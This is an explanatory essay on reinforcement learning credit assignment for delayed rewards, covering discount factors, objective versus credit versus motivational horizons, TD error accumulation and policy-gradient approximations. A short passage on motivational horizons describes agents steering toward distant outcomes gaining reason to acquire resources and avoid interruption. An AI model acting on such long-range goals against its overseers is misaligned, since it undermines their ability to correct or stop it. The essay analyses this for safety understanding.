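# How credit assignment for delayed rewards sets the horizons that AI agents learn

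## Late rewards and three meanings of "horizon"

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and sometimes receives a reward, which is a number that scores how things are going. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. But a reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, with many irrelevant actions in between. Working out which earlier actions deserve reinforcement for a later reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. Marvin Minsky posed it in 1961, when he asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers still agree on little more than that informal question, and that the mathematical nature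 of credit remains poorly defined.

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview with one of the founders of the field, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that someone who starts a company may wait ten years for the one payout that settles whether it was worth it, yet people find smaller signs of progress to work by. He asked how an AI would do that. Sutton replied that the field knows this very well from games. A chess program has one long-term goal, to win, but it can learn to predict whether it will win. When it takes an opponent's piece, the prediction goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton thinks the same thing happens with the ten-year company, where progress raises the estimated chance of success and the rise rewards the steps that produced it.

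Sutton had in mind temporal-difference learning, which he developed with Andrew Barto. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, a profile of the two in Communications of the ACM on their Turing Award, describes the method in the same terms and adds that neuroscientists later noticed similar behaviour in the brain's dopamine system. Sutton points to TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's program, which learned backgammon this way and beat the best human players. But a computer can play many games of backgammon, and each ends quickly. The much stronger claim about the startup is that a learned prediction can replace a ten-year wait in an undertaking that nobody can repeat at will. Whether that is true depends on where the prediction comes from and how wrong it can be.

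### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. A chess program's policy assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. An *episode* is one complete run of the task in training, such as one game of chess, and no reward after it ends counts toward it. The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode (many methods first shrink the later rewards by a discount factor). If a win gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, every move in a won game has a return of 1, including the blunders, so the return of a single game is weak evidence of how good any one move was.

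The *value function*, v(s), is the expected return from a state s under a given policy. With the chess rewards above, it is the probability of winning. If the program wins six games in ten from some position, that position has a value of 0.6. The value also depends on the policy, so a position with a forced mate in nine has a value of 1 for a program that finds the mate and maybe 0.5 for one that doesn't.

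Nobody knows the value function of a complicated task, so engineers train a second network (or a second output of the first one) to estimate it. This estimate is called the *critic*. The value function is correct by definition, while the critic is a guess and usually a bad one early in training. The two are easy to conflate, as Sutton does in his answer when he speaks of "a value function which predicts the long-term outcome".

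The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Write q(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The advantage is then

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s).

If a knight sacrifice from the position worth 0.6 leads to a win 70% of the time, its advantage is 0.1, so training should make it more likely. An action with a negative advantage should become less likely, even if it often precedes a win.

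None of this changes the reward in Sutton's example. If the designers rewarded the program for capturing pieces, it could learn to capture pieces and lose games. Reinforcing a rise in the predicted chance of winning is safer, because an accurate prediction falls when a capture allows checkmate. This protection depends on how accurate the prediction is.

### Waiting for the result or estimating it

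One way to judge an action is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that followed, called the *Monte Carlo return*. According to Sutton, AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a human at Go in 2016, learned this way and "waited to see the final outcomes". The Monte Carlo return is right on average however long the delay, because it uses no estimates. But it is noisy, because it also includes the effects of every later action and of chance.

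A made-up example shows how bad the noise can get. Suppose a founder can choose between two plans for her first month, one with a 40% chance of landing a paying customer that month and the other with a 60% chance. Companies with an early customer succeed 20% of the time, companies without one succeed 10% of the time, and her choice has no other effect. Her overall chance of success is then 14% with the first plan and 16% with the second. A learner trained only on final outcomes would need about 2,500 companies per plan before the two-point gap reached two standard errors, and each outcome would take ten years to arrive.

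The alternative is *bootstrapping*, using a learned estimate in place of rewards not yet observed. A critic that had already learned the 20% and the 10% could score each plan at the end of the month. Its scores of 0.2 or 0.1 would vary far less than the final outcomes of 1 or 0, so about 50 companies per plan would be enough. In this best case for Sutton's mechanism, the learner needs roughly a fiftieth of the trials, and each trial takes a month.

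Suppose the founder has a third plan, which is to promise the customer a feature that the company cannot build. She is certain to get the customer, but her real chance of success drops to 2%. If the critic's only input is whether the company has a customer, it still gives this plan 0.2, more than either honest plan. The error is bias in the critic's estimate, so with a fixed critic, more months of data only make the learner more likely to settle on the wrong plan. Correcting it requires training the critic on how such companies ended up, with an input that distinguishes a sound sale from a reckless promise.

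Bootstrapping still requires waiting for slow outcomes, but the wait happens while the critic is trained, and one set of outcomes can then inform many later decisions. This helps when new situations resemble old ones. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, which accepts some bias in return for lower variance. They add that engineers often have no choice, since full Monte Carlo estimates can take too much computation and memory when episodes are very long.

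Sutton's answer about the startup therefore depends heavily on how much a new company resembles earlier ones. Later in the interview, though, he says that good performance depends on generalising well from one state to another, and that the field has no methods that are good at this. A critic for ten-year companies would need that ability, since no new company repeats an old one. Patel thought Sutton too pessimistic and pointed to the improvement of coding agents. But if Sutton is right about generalisation, his mechanism should work much less well for companies than for chess.

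### A task with one choice

A much smaller task, called the delayed-choice task here, isolates the delay. At step 0, an agent chooses between a reward of 0.1 immediately and a reward of 1 after T steps. The episode always runs to step T, and the agent's later actions don't change either reward.

The undiscounted sum of rewards is ten times larger for waiting, whatever the value of T. An agent that starts out choosing at random will soon try both options, so a lack of exploration would not explain a failure to wait. If training still produces an agent that takes the 0.1, either the objective gave the late reward less weight, or the credit for that reward did not reach step 0 in usable form. Both failures produce the same behavior but need different fixes.

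Unlike the startup, the delayed-choice task doesn't require the right actions after the first decision. Pignatelli and colleagues separate delays in which success still depends on taking the right later actions from delays in which later actions hardly matter. Their example of the first kind is a task where an agent must pick up a key and later open a door. Taking the key is worth nothing under a policy that never goes to the door. In the delayed-choice task, the agent decides at step 0 and the rest is idle time. The task can still be hard to learn because most credit-assignment methods favor recent actions, so they tend to reinforce whatever the agent did shortly before the reward, which here would be the idle actions.

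*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring the delay in a task by its *credit assignment length*, which is roughly the number of steps before the gain from the better action becomes noticeable. A policy's length is the largest value over the histories it visits, and a task's length is the smallest value among its optimal policies. In the delayed-choice task the length is T, because the agent that waited looks worse off until the late reward arrives. The measure has not become standard, and Pignatelli and colleagues report that the field has no agreed way to diagnose delayed effects.

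### Objective, credit and motivation

Credit assignment length describes what a task demands. What a training run supplies is a separate matter, and the word "horizon" gets used for at least three parts of it:

- The *objective horizon* is how far ahead the training objective counts reward. Designers set it, mainly through the length of the episode and the discount factor.
- The *credit horizon* is the longest delay over which the actual updates still reflect a consequence with useful accuracy. It depends on the algorithm, on the quality of the critic, and on how much data there is to average out the noise.
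- The *motivational horizon* is how far ahead the outcomes lie that the trained policy in fact steers toward. Nobody sets this directly. The evidence for it is behaviour, especially in situations that differ from training.

The motivational horizon is the one that matters for safety. An agent that steers toward distant outcomes has more reason to acquire resources and avoid interruption, because both help it bring about almost any later outcome. People who train an agent on short tasks to keep it short-sighted are assuming that its motivational horizon follows the other two.

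A longer credit horizon usually takes more computing resources. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), which also uses the term, discusses backpropagation through time, a way of training networks with memory by sending corrections backwards through their earlier steps. The computer has to keep a record of all the steps it sends corrections through, so the memory it needs grows with the credit horizon. Eligibility propagation, a less demanding rule, keeps a fading trace of recent activity and uses the same amount of resources at every step, but the fading limits how far back it can assign credit.

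The horizons can differ, for example in the delayed-choice task with T = 1,000 and no discounting. The objective counts the late reward in full, so the objective horizon is 1,000 steps. But if the critic starts at 0 for every state and each update looks only one step ahead, the credit horizon is at first about one step. Taking the small reward scores 0.1 + 0 and waiting scores 0 + 0, so the first updates favour the small reward. Further training may carry the late reward back through the critic, state by state. But if the policy has almost stopped waiting by then, the critic will have few episodes from which to learn that waiting is better.

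A policy can also be short-sighted even when credit for a late reward reaches the action that led to it. Suppose an agent is trained on complete Monte Carlo returns until it always waits, and that in every training episode, pressing a blue button means waiting and pressing a red one takes the 0.1. The agent may have learned to value the later reward, or it may have learned only to press blue. Both policies earn the full return, so training doesn't favour either. If the colours are then swapped, an agent that only learned to press blue will take the 0.1.

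The opposite mismatch is more worrying. A judge with long business experience might score each of an agent's decisions immediately, by how much it improves a company's prospects ten years out. If training counts only this score, the objective horizon and the credit horizon are both a single step. The agent might learn only what pleases the judge. Or it might pick up the judge's way of thinking and keep pursuing the ten-year result when no judge is scoring it. No one could tell which had happened from the training scores alone. Language models might also learn long-term goals without any such judge. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on text by people who plan years ahead, so they may start with goals that extend beyond any episode.

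## How discounting shortens the objective

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a discounted objective multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. The return from step t is then

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004%. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full.

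Engineers use one of two numbers to describe how far ahead an agent looks at a given γ. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. The *half-life*, roughly 0.69/(1−γ), is the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight. At γ = 0.99 these are 100 and 69 steps, and at γ = 0.999 they are 1,000 and 693. Rewards beyond both points still count, and those beyond the effective horizon carry 37% of the total weight. These definitions are conventions, and others are in use. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), for example, defines the "horizon length" h by γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), which gives 199 steps at γ = 0.99.

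### The delayed choice with a discount

In the delayed-choice task, the agent takes 0.1 immediately or waits T steps for a reward of 1. Discounting makes the delayed reward worth γ^T, so the agent should wait only while γ^T is more than 0.1. This means waiting up to about 229 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 2,301 steps at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99 and T = 230, even an agent with a perfect critic and unlimited data takes the 0.1. Better credit assignment can't change this, because the small reward has the higher discounted value.

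The break-even delay depends on the rewards as well as on γ. The agent waits well past its effective horizon of 100 steps because the late reward is ten times larger. If the immediate reward were 0.9, the same agent would wait only 10 steps.

Discounting therefore shrinks distant rewards without removing them from the objective. At γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a late reward of 1 is worth far less than the immediate 0.1, but a late reward of 2,400 would be worth more. If the episode instead ended at step 229, no later reward would count, however large. At γ = 0.99, a reward must be ten times larger for every 229 steps of delay to keep the same discounted value. A lower γ raises that requirement but does not guarantee a short-sighted agent, because a large enough reward can still outweigh the discount.

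### What counts as a step

The formula gives the horizon in steps but doesn't fix how long a step lasts. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is a step, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 tokens, about one paragraph. If a step is a whole turn, in which the model writes a message or uses a tool and then gets a response, the horizon is 100 turns. At 500 tokens per turn, that is 50,000 tokens. A designer who treated each token as a step would need γ = 0.99998 to get the same horizon.

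The same ambiguity arises in games, where a program that acts on every fourth frame has a horizon four times as long in game time as one that acts on every frame with the same γ. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) avoids it by multiplying 1/(1−γ) by the duration of a step and reporting horizons in game time.

### Why engineers discount when they want the total

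Most people who train agents care about the undiscounted total, such as the final score in an Atari game. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, call discounting a "biased proxy" for that total. Engineers accept the bias because discounting makes learning easier.

One benefit of discounting is that it lowers the variance of the return. If every step adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to the reward, the undiscounted total over a 20,000-step episode has a noise variance of 20,000. At γ = 0.99, the noise variance of the discounted return is at most about 50, however long the episode.

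The saving depends on assuming that what happens soon after an action is more likely to be its result. In *Is temporal discounting all you need?*, a blog post of self-described half-baked thoughts, Budiono (2022) gives the example of a student with a quiz every Friday. The reward for studying is the quiz score, but the week's total reward also includes the student's enjoyment of Thursday's dinner, which is noise for judging the value of studying. Budiono thinks the assumption suits fast games such as Space Invaders. It is backwards in the quiz example, though, because discounting shrinks Friday's score more than Thursday's dinner.

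Discounting also reduces overfitting, the tendency to learn accidents of a limited data set. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from data how their actions change the world and then plan with that estimate. Planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. According to Jiang and colleagues, this is because the horizon controls the complexity of the class of policies the planner chooses from. At γ = 0 only the immediate rewards matter, so mistakes about where actions lead can't affect the plan. As γ rises, more policies become candidates, and more of them can look best by accident.

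For temporal-difference learning, the link to standard remedies for overfitting is exact. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that training a critic with a reduced discount factor γ gives the same sequence of updates as training it with the intended factor γₑ plus a penalty of

(γₑ − γ)/(2γ) × (the critic's estimate)²

once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled to match. Using 0.9 in place of 0.99 amounts to a penalty of 0.05 times the squared estimate, which pulls the estimates towards zero. In random problems on a 4×4 grid, a lower γ brought the estimates closer to the true values for γₑ = 0.99 when data was scarce. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent was slow to move around the whole grid. An ordinary penalty on the size of the critic's parameters worked about as well in these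 small problems, though the two methods sometimes differed with neural networks.

This weakens the case for discounting in tasks with late rewards. If a penalty on the parameters gives a similar benefit, an engineer could try that first, without changing the objective. The shrinkage also does harm when the only large reward comes at the end. In the delayed-choice task with T = 500, the state just after choosing to wait has an undiscounted value of 1, but a critic trained perfectly with γ = 0.99 assigns it a value below 0.01.

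Long-horizon values may also be harder for neural networks to represent. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the score was the total undiscounted reward. They tried five discount factors for the critic, from 0.95 to 1, and the best was always below 1.

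Zhang and colleagues then tested whether discounting helps only because it lowers variance. At each state they sampled several extra actions and averaged the results into the critic's training target, which should reduce noise. This did little harm with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 1 it made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks, apparently because the critic made poor predictions for states it had not trained on. In another test they replaced the discount with a fixed cut-off after H steps, which shortens the horizon without scaling down the noise, and an intermediate H usually did best. So the length of the horizon seems to be a difficulty in itself, although they don't claim that the difficulty always rises with γ.

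Romoff and colleagues try to keep the long horizon and still learn the easy parts of it quickly. Their method, TD(Δ), uses a ladder of discount factors, by default doubling the effective horizon at each rung. The lowest rung is an ordinary short-horizon critic. Each higher rung learns only the difference W between the value at its own discount factor and the value V at the factor one rung down, and adding up the rungs gives the long-horizon value. Writing γ for a rung's own factor, γ′ for the factor below it, and s⁺ for the next state, the difference satisfies

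W(s) = expected value of (γ − γ′) V(s⁺) + γ W(s⁺).

Each rung therefore treats a small share of the value from the rung below as its reward. The short-horizon rungs can learn faster, with their own settings, and the method improved scores in Atari games with frequent rewards. When the only reward comes late, the short-horizon rungs contribute much less. With discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 and a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away, the value at 0.999 is 0.61, and the two lower rungs together contribute less than 0.01 to that total.

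### How close to 1 is close enough

Discounting does not always change which policy is best. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a threshold γ₀ below 1 such that the same policies are optimal for every discount factor between γ₀ and 1. These policies are called *Blackwell optimal*, after David Blackwell, and they also earn the highest possible long-run average reward per step. A designer who wants to maximize that average could therefore, in principle, do so by solving a discounted problem with a discount factor above γ₀.

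However, γ₀ depends on the problem. In the delayed-choice task it is 0.1^(1/T), which is about 0.9977 for a delay of 1,000 steps and 0.9999977 for a delay of a million. It is higher when the two rewards are closer in value. With an immediate reward of 0.9 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the agent waits only if its effective horizon exceeds about 9,500 steps. The theorem guarantees that the threshold exists, but finding it generally requires knowledge of the task that the agent is supposed to gain from training. Raising γ toward 1 also brings back more of the variance that discounting removes.

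### The weight that practical algorithms leave out

So far the discounted objective has been a clear, if short-sighted, goal. Many algorithms don't quite pursue it. A *policy gradient* method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, that direction is the expected value of

Σ γ^t × q(S_t, A_t) × ψ(S_t, A_t)

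summed over the steps t, where S_t and A_t are the state and action at step t, q is the expected discounted return after the action, and ψ is the parameter change that makes the action more likely. Discounting enters twice. Inside q, it shrinks the rewards that come long after the action. The outer factor γ^t shrinks the whole contribution of decisions that come late in the episode.

Most implementations keep the discount inside q and drop the outer γ^t, because otherwise the agent would learn almost nothing about the later part of a long episode. At γ = 0.99, the outer factor would give a decision at step 1,000 a weight of 0.00004. Without the factor, every decision gets equal weight, and the update evaluates each one by the discounted rewards that follow it. In effect, the horizon moves along with the agent, which learns to act competently throughout the episode but is still short-sighted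 at every step.

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that, in general, the usual update is not the gradient of any objective. Their counterexample has two decisions, each controlled by one parameter. In the first, the agent either continues or ends the episode, and in the second it either collects a reward of 1 or gets nothing. The usual update multiplies the change to the first parameter by γ and leaves the change to the second at full strength. If these changes were slopes of a single objective, the effect of the second parameter on the first slope would equal the effect of the first parameter on the second slope. For any γ below 1 these two effects differ, so no such objective exists.

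Nota and Thomas also show that the usual update can go badly wrong. In one example with γ = 0, the agent must use the same policy in every state. Always choosing action 1 earns rewards of +1, −2 and +100, and always choosing action 2 earns −1, +2 and −100. The proper discounted gradient depends only on the first reward, so it favours action 1. The usual update adds the immediate effects of both decisions. Action 2 is worse by 2 in the first decision but better by 4 in the second, so the policy drifts to action 2, which is the worst possible result with or without discounting. Nobody trains with γ = 0 on such a task, but Nota and Thomas say similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 and above in long tasks, and neural networks routinely share parameters between states.

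A later paper gives a more useful picture of what the update does. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, starts from an exact identity, writing V for the discounted value:

undiscounted total = expected value of V(S_0) + (1−γ) × [V(S_1) + V(S_2) + …]

A policy can raise the right-hand side by making the states it visits more valuable or by visiting better states. The usual update follows only the first effect, as *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) also points out. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) extends the identity to any pair of discount factors and interprets the update as a partial gradient. The second effect is the one that matters in the delayed-choice task, because waiting raises the total by leading to states close to the late reward. At γ = 0.99, those states are too far away to noticeably affect the value of the first decision.

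Nota proved that the resulting error is at most a constant times 1−γ. If γ approaches 1 fast enough relative to a shrinking learning rate, training has the standard convergence guarantees for the undiscounted total. This partly justifies using a high γ, but the constant grows with the number of states and the size of the possible returns, so the bound is weak for a long task at any particular γ. The guarantees also allow training to converge to a policy that is only locally optimal.

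It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nota and Thomas reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight leave out the outer factor. Only one of the original papers mentions it. But in the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas say that the theorem doesn't directly cover several of the complete algorithms, including PPO, which optimises a substitute objective on each fixed batch of data.

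Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, which omits the outer factor γ^t, with a version that restores it. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of 12 tasks, even when the score was the discounted return. They attribute this to the later steps, which help the network learn useful features. To check, they built a third version in which the later steps trained a second output of the same network and did not directly change the policy that acted. It beat the version with the factor in all eight of those tasks. Then they flipped the sign of every reward after the point where γ^t falls below 0.05, so that training on late steps favored the wrong actions in early ones. Ordinary PPO now lost by a large margin in 10 of 12 tasks, which shows that omitting the factor is risky when late decisions differ from early ones.

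### OpenAI Five and Agent57

If a low γ makes learning easier and a high γ is closer to the real goal, one compromise is to raise γ during training. OpenAI (2018) reported doing this with OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2, raising γ from 0.998 (a half-life of 46 seconds) to 0.9997 (a half-life of five minutes). A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the program's steps. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. OpenAI Five used a scaled-up PPO and beat the world champions in April 2019, although many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long horizons to need new methods, such as splitting a task into a hierarchy of subtasks.

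Berner and colleagues later took a skilled agent trained with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued training it with longer ones. Its win rate against the starting agent rose as the horizon lengthened, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. They concluded that their training could assign credit accurately over those periods.

The experiment shows that a longer objective horizon helped, but it is weaker evidence about the credit horizon. The agent also received rewards for intermediate successes such as collecting resources, so it rarely had to wait many minutes for any feedback. A longer horizon also gives more weight to rewards three or four minutes away, which might explain the improvement. Even with a 12-minute horizon, at the start of a 45-minute game a win at the end has only about 2% of its full weight. OpenAI ran a more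 direct test in its earlier work on the one-against-one version of the game. With rewards only for winning or losing, training was about ten times slower and levelled off for a while, though the agent still reached the level of semi-professional players.

*Agent57* (2020) describes a program for Atari games with 32 settings, each of which pairs a discount factor with a weight on exploration. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, which correspond to effective horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps. A separate component, the meta-controller, chooses among the settings using results from recent episodes. Designers therefore don't have to guess one γ for games that need very different amounts of foresight, but they still have to choose the range.

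### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a score derived from people's preferences. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) call γ = 1, or no discounting, "common practice" in RLHF, and they keep it when training models to reason at length about mathematics. The model usually gets a single reward, after its last token. With γ = 0.99 per token, the first token of a 10,000-token answer would receive about 10^−44 of that reward. Discounting also has less benefit here. Yuan and colleagues point out that returns in robot and Atari tasks are noisy because rewards accumulate throughout the task, which doesn't happen when there is only one reward at the end.

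Unlike the delayed-choice task, a task with a single final reward offers no small early reward, so discounting can only favor finishing sooner. An answer of L tokens with final reward R has a discounted return of about γ^L × R, which penalizes length. With γ = 0.9999 and R = 1, a correct answer is worth 0.82 after 2,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. A model with a 50% chance of being right after 2,000 tokens would then get a higher expected return by answering (0.41) than by thinking for another 8,000 tokens and being certain (0.37). A designer might want this if computing time is expensive, but it trains the model to stop early on hard problems.

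Discounting by turn penalizes extra turns rather than extra tokens. At 0.99 per turn, an agent that finishes a task in 50 turns keeps 61% of the final reward, whether its turns are 100 tokens long or 5,000. This gives it a reason to do more work in each turn, but not to write less. With γ = 1, neither penalty applies and the length of the episode alone sets the objective horizon, although the trace parameter λ can still keep the final reward from reaching the early tokens.

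## Critics trained by temporal differences

Even when the objective counts a late reward in full, a critic can credit early actions for it only after learning to predict it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the critic one step at a time. When the agent moves from state s to state s⁺ and receives a reward r, the critic's estimate V(s) changes to

V(s) + α × [r + γ V(s⁺) − V(s)]

The sum r + γ V(s⁺) is the target, and the *TD error* is the target minus the current estimate V(s). The learning rate α sets how much of that error one update removes. The *TD loss* is the average squared TD error over the training data, and engineers watch it to see how well the critic is fitting its targets. Since each target contains the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, a late reward affects the value of an early state only after it has changed the values of the states in between.

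### How fast a reward moves back

Take a chain of states that the agent always walks from start to finish, with one reward of 1 at the end, no discount, and all estimates starting at 0. The agent updates each state as it leaves it. In the first episode only the last state has a target above 0, so its estimate rises to α and the others stay at 0. In the second episode the state before it has a target of α, and its estimate rises to α². Write V(d, n) for the estimate d steps from the end after n episodes, with V(0, n) = 1 standing for the reward itself. Then

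V(d, n+1) = (1−α) V(d, n) + α V(d−1, n)

The same equation describes a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. To get at least d heads in n+1 tosses, you need either at least d heads in the first n tosses and then a tail, or at least d−1 heads in the first n and then a head. So V(d, n) is exactly the probability of at least d heads in n tosses, P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ d).

At α = 0.1, a state 100 steps from the end therefore takes about 1,000 episodes to reach half its true value. Its estimate stays near zero for most of that time, then rises from about 0.15 after 900 episodes to 0.85 after 1,100, because the reward moves back as a fairly sharp front that covers one state every ten episodes. Monte Carlo training at the same learning rate moves every state's estimate a tenth of the way toward 1 in each episode, so all of them pass the halfway mark after seven episodes, whatever their distance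 from the end.

In the delayed-choice task with the reward 100 steps away, the critic's value estimate for waiting exceeds the immediate reward of 0.1 only after about 880 episodes in which the agent waited. If the policy has drifted to waiting in 1% of episodes, reaching that point takes about 88,000 episodes in total.

There are ways to speed this up. With α = 1 the front moves one state per episode, and updating the states in reverse order would then carry the reward to the start in a single episode. But outcomes in most tasks are noisy, and a critic needs a small α to average the noise out. At α = 0.1, reversing the order only cuts the 1,000 episodes to about 900. Engineers also store old experience and train on it repeatedly, which saves new episodes but not updates. (Slow propagation also motivated RUDDER, a method that moves a late reward back to the steps that earned it.)

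None of this affects the values the critic converges to. The estimates stop changing only when each one equals its target. In this chain, the last state's target is 1 and every other state's target is the estimate for the next state, so every estimate ends at 1, however long the chain is. TD learning with γ = 1 therefore does not shorten the objective's horizon the way discounting does. If it produces a short-sighted agent, either the late reward has not yet propagated to the early states or the estimates have picked up errors along the way.

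### Small errors that add up

A neural network never matches all of its targets exactly. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, worked out what the remaining mismatches do to the value of the first state. Consider a fixed policy in a task without randomness, so that the agent always passes through the same H steps, and suppose that the critic knows the value at the end. Let the residual e(t) be the critic's estimate at step t minus its target, r(t) + V(t+1), and let ε(t) be the estimate minus the true value. The true values satisfy v(t) = r(t) + v(t+1) exactly. Subtracting that from the critic's version gives

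e(t) = ε(t) − ε(t+1)

The error at one step is therefore its own residual plus the error at the next step. Repeating this to the end of the episode gives

ε(t) = e(t) + e(t+1) + … + e(H−1)

This identity holds for any critic at any point in training. If every estimate is 0.01 above its target, the estimate for the first state of a 1,000-step episode is 10 too high.

The size of the sum depends on whether the residuals cancel. Xu and colleagues model them as random across training runs, with zero mean, the same variance at every step and for every episode length, and only weak correlation between distant steps. The variances then add up. Since the variance of one residual is the TD loss L, the typical error at the start is about √(H × L), up to a constant that depends on how neighbouring residuals are correlated. With L = 0.01, this error is 1 at H = 100 and 10 at H = 10,000. In the delayed-choice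 task with T = 100, an error of 1 is larger than the difference of 0.9 between the two rewards. Keeping the error at the start to 0.1 would require a TD loss of 0.0001 for 100 steps and 0.000001 for 10,000.

An engineer who watches only the TD loss would miss the problem, because the loss measures how well neighbouring estimates agree with one another. In a long sequence, neighbouring estimates can agree well even when those at the far end are badly wrong.

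If the residuals all have the same sign, the error grows in proportion to H rather than its square root, and residuals of 0.1 add up to 1,000 over 10,000 steps. According to Xu and colleagues, this can happen when all the rewards are negative and something in the training shrinks the critic's estimates toward zero. Residuals of alternating sign can cancel and leave an error much smaller than the square root predicts. A critic that stores a separate number for every state of a small task can converge exactly, leaving no residuals to add up.

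Discounting limits how much error accumulates, because each residual loses weight with distance, just as rewards do. At γ = 0.99 and L = 0.01, the error at the start of the episode levels off at about 0.7, however long the episode is. This may partly explain why critics with γ below 1 do better in practice, although discounting also shortens the objective's horizon.

### Looking several steps ahead

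Another way to limit the error is to put fewer estimates between the start and the end. An *n-step target* adds up the next n observed rewards before using the critic's guess:

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+n−1) + V(t+n)

An n-step target is ordinary TD when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n covers the rest of the episode. In the chain above, 10-step targets carry the reward back ten states at a time, so a state 100 steps from the end takes about 100 episodes to reach half its value. An episode of H steps also has only H/n residuals to add up.

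The drawback of n-step targets appears when the data come from someone else's behaviour, such as a human operator or an older version of the policy, because the rewards in the target reflect what that person or policy did next. If an operator makes a good move and drops the object four steps later, a 10-step target lowers the estimated value of the good move. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives a small grid example in which n-step backups undervalue a useful first move because the recorded path later ran into a penalty.

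Xu and colleagues combine both effects in one formula. Write A for the average advantage of the logged actions that the targets run through, measured against the policy that the critic is supposed to evaluate. Then

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

where L is now the loss on the n-step targets. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second grows. Suppose H = 10,000 and L = 0.01. Going from n = 1 to n = 100 cuts the first source of error from 10 to 1. But if the logged actions are worse than the policy's by just 0.001 each on average, the second source adds 9.9, and the total is almost back where it started. More data would not help, because the logged mistakes all push the estimate in the same direction.

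When the data come from the current policy, A is zero by the definition of advantage. The only bias in longer targets then comes from the critic's guess at their end, but they are noisier because they include more observed rewards. Bad logged actions are therefore most harmful in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself.

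### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether errors accumulate this way. They used a combination lock task with H states in a row and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives an undiscounted reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so it has to learn all H correct actions. The order of the states and the correct actions are random, so the network has no pattern to exploit.

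One experiment compared 1-step and 64-step targets for training a deep Q-network on combination-lock tasks with 256 to 4,096 states. The network is a critic that estimates the return of each action, so it also serves as the policy. The data covered the states evenly, so exploration was not an issue. As the locks got longer, the success rate of the 1-step version fell faster. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the 1-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

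The measured success rate matters here because a large value error doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. At state i of the lock, counting from 0, the right action has a true value of −(H−i) and the wrong one −(H+1), a difference of i+1. In a lock with 4,096 states, the first choice is between values of −4,096 and −4,097. The same error of 50 in both values would not change the choice, but an error of 2 in only one of them could reverse it.

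The comparison also strongly favored 64-step targets. In its data, the agent took either 64 correct actions in a row or 64 wrong ones, so a later mistake never spoiled the target of a correct action. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time replacing each later action in a 64-step recording with the wrong one at a small probability. The 64-step critic diverged even at the lowest rate, which left 88% of the recordings without added mistakes. The added mistakes did not affect the 1-step critic, but it still got much worse on longer locks.

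The error grew much faster than the square-root law predicts. Going from 512 to 4,096 states should multiply it by √8, or about 2.8, if the loss stays the same. Xu and colleagues measured an increase of roughly a thousandfold, on clean data. Even residuals of constant size that all had the same sign would only increase the error by a factor of eight. The identity behind the law still has to hold, so the residuals must have been far larger on the longer locks, which contradicts the noise model.

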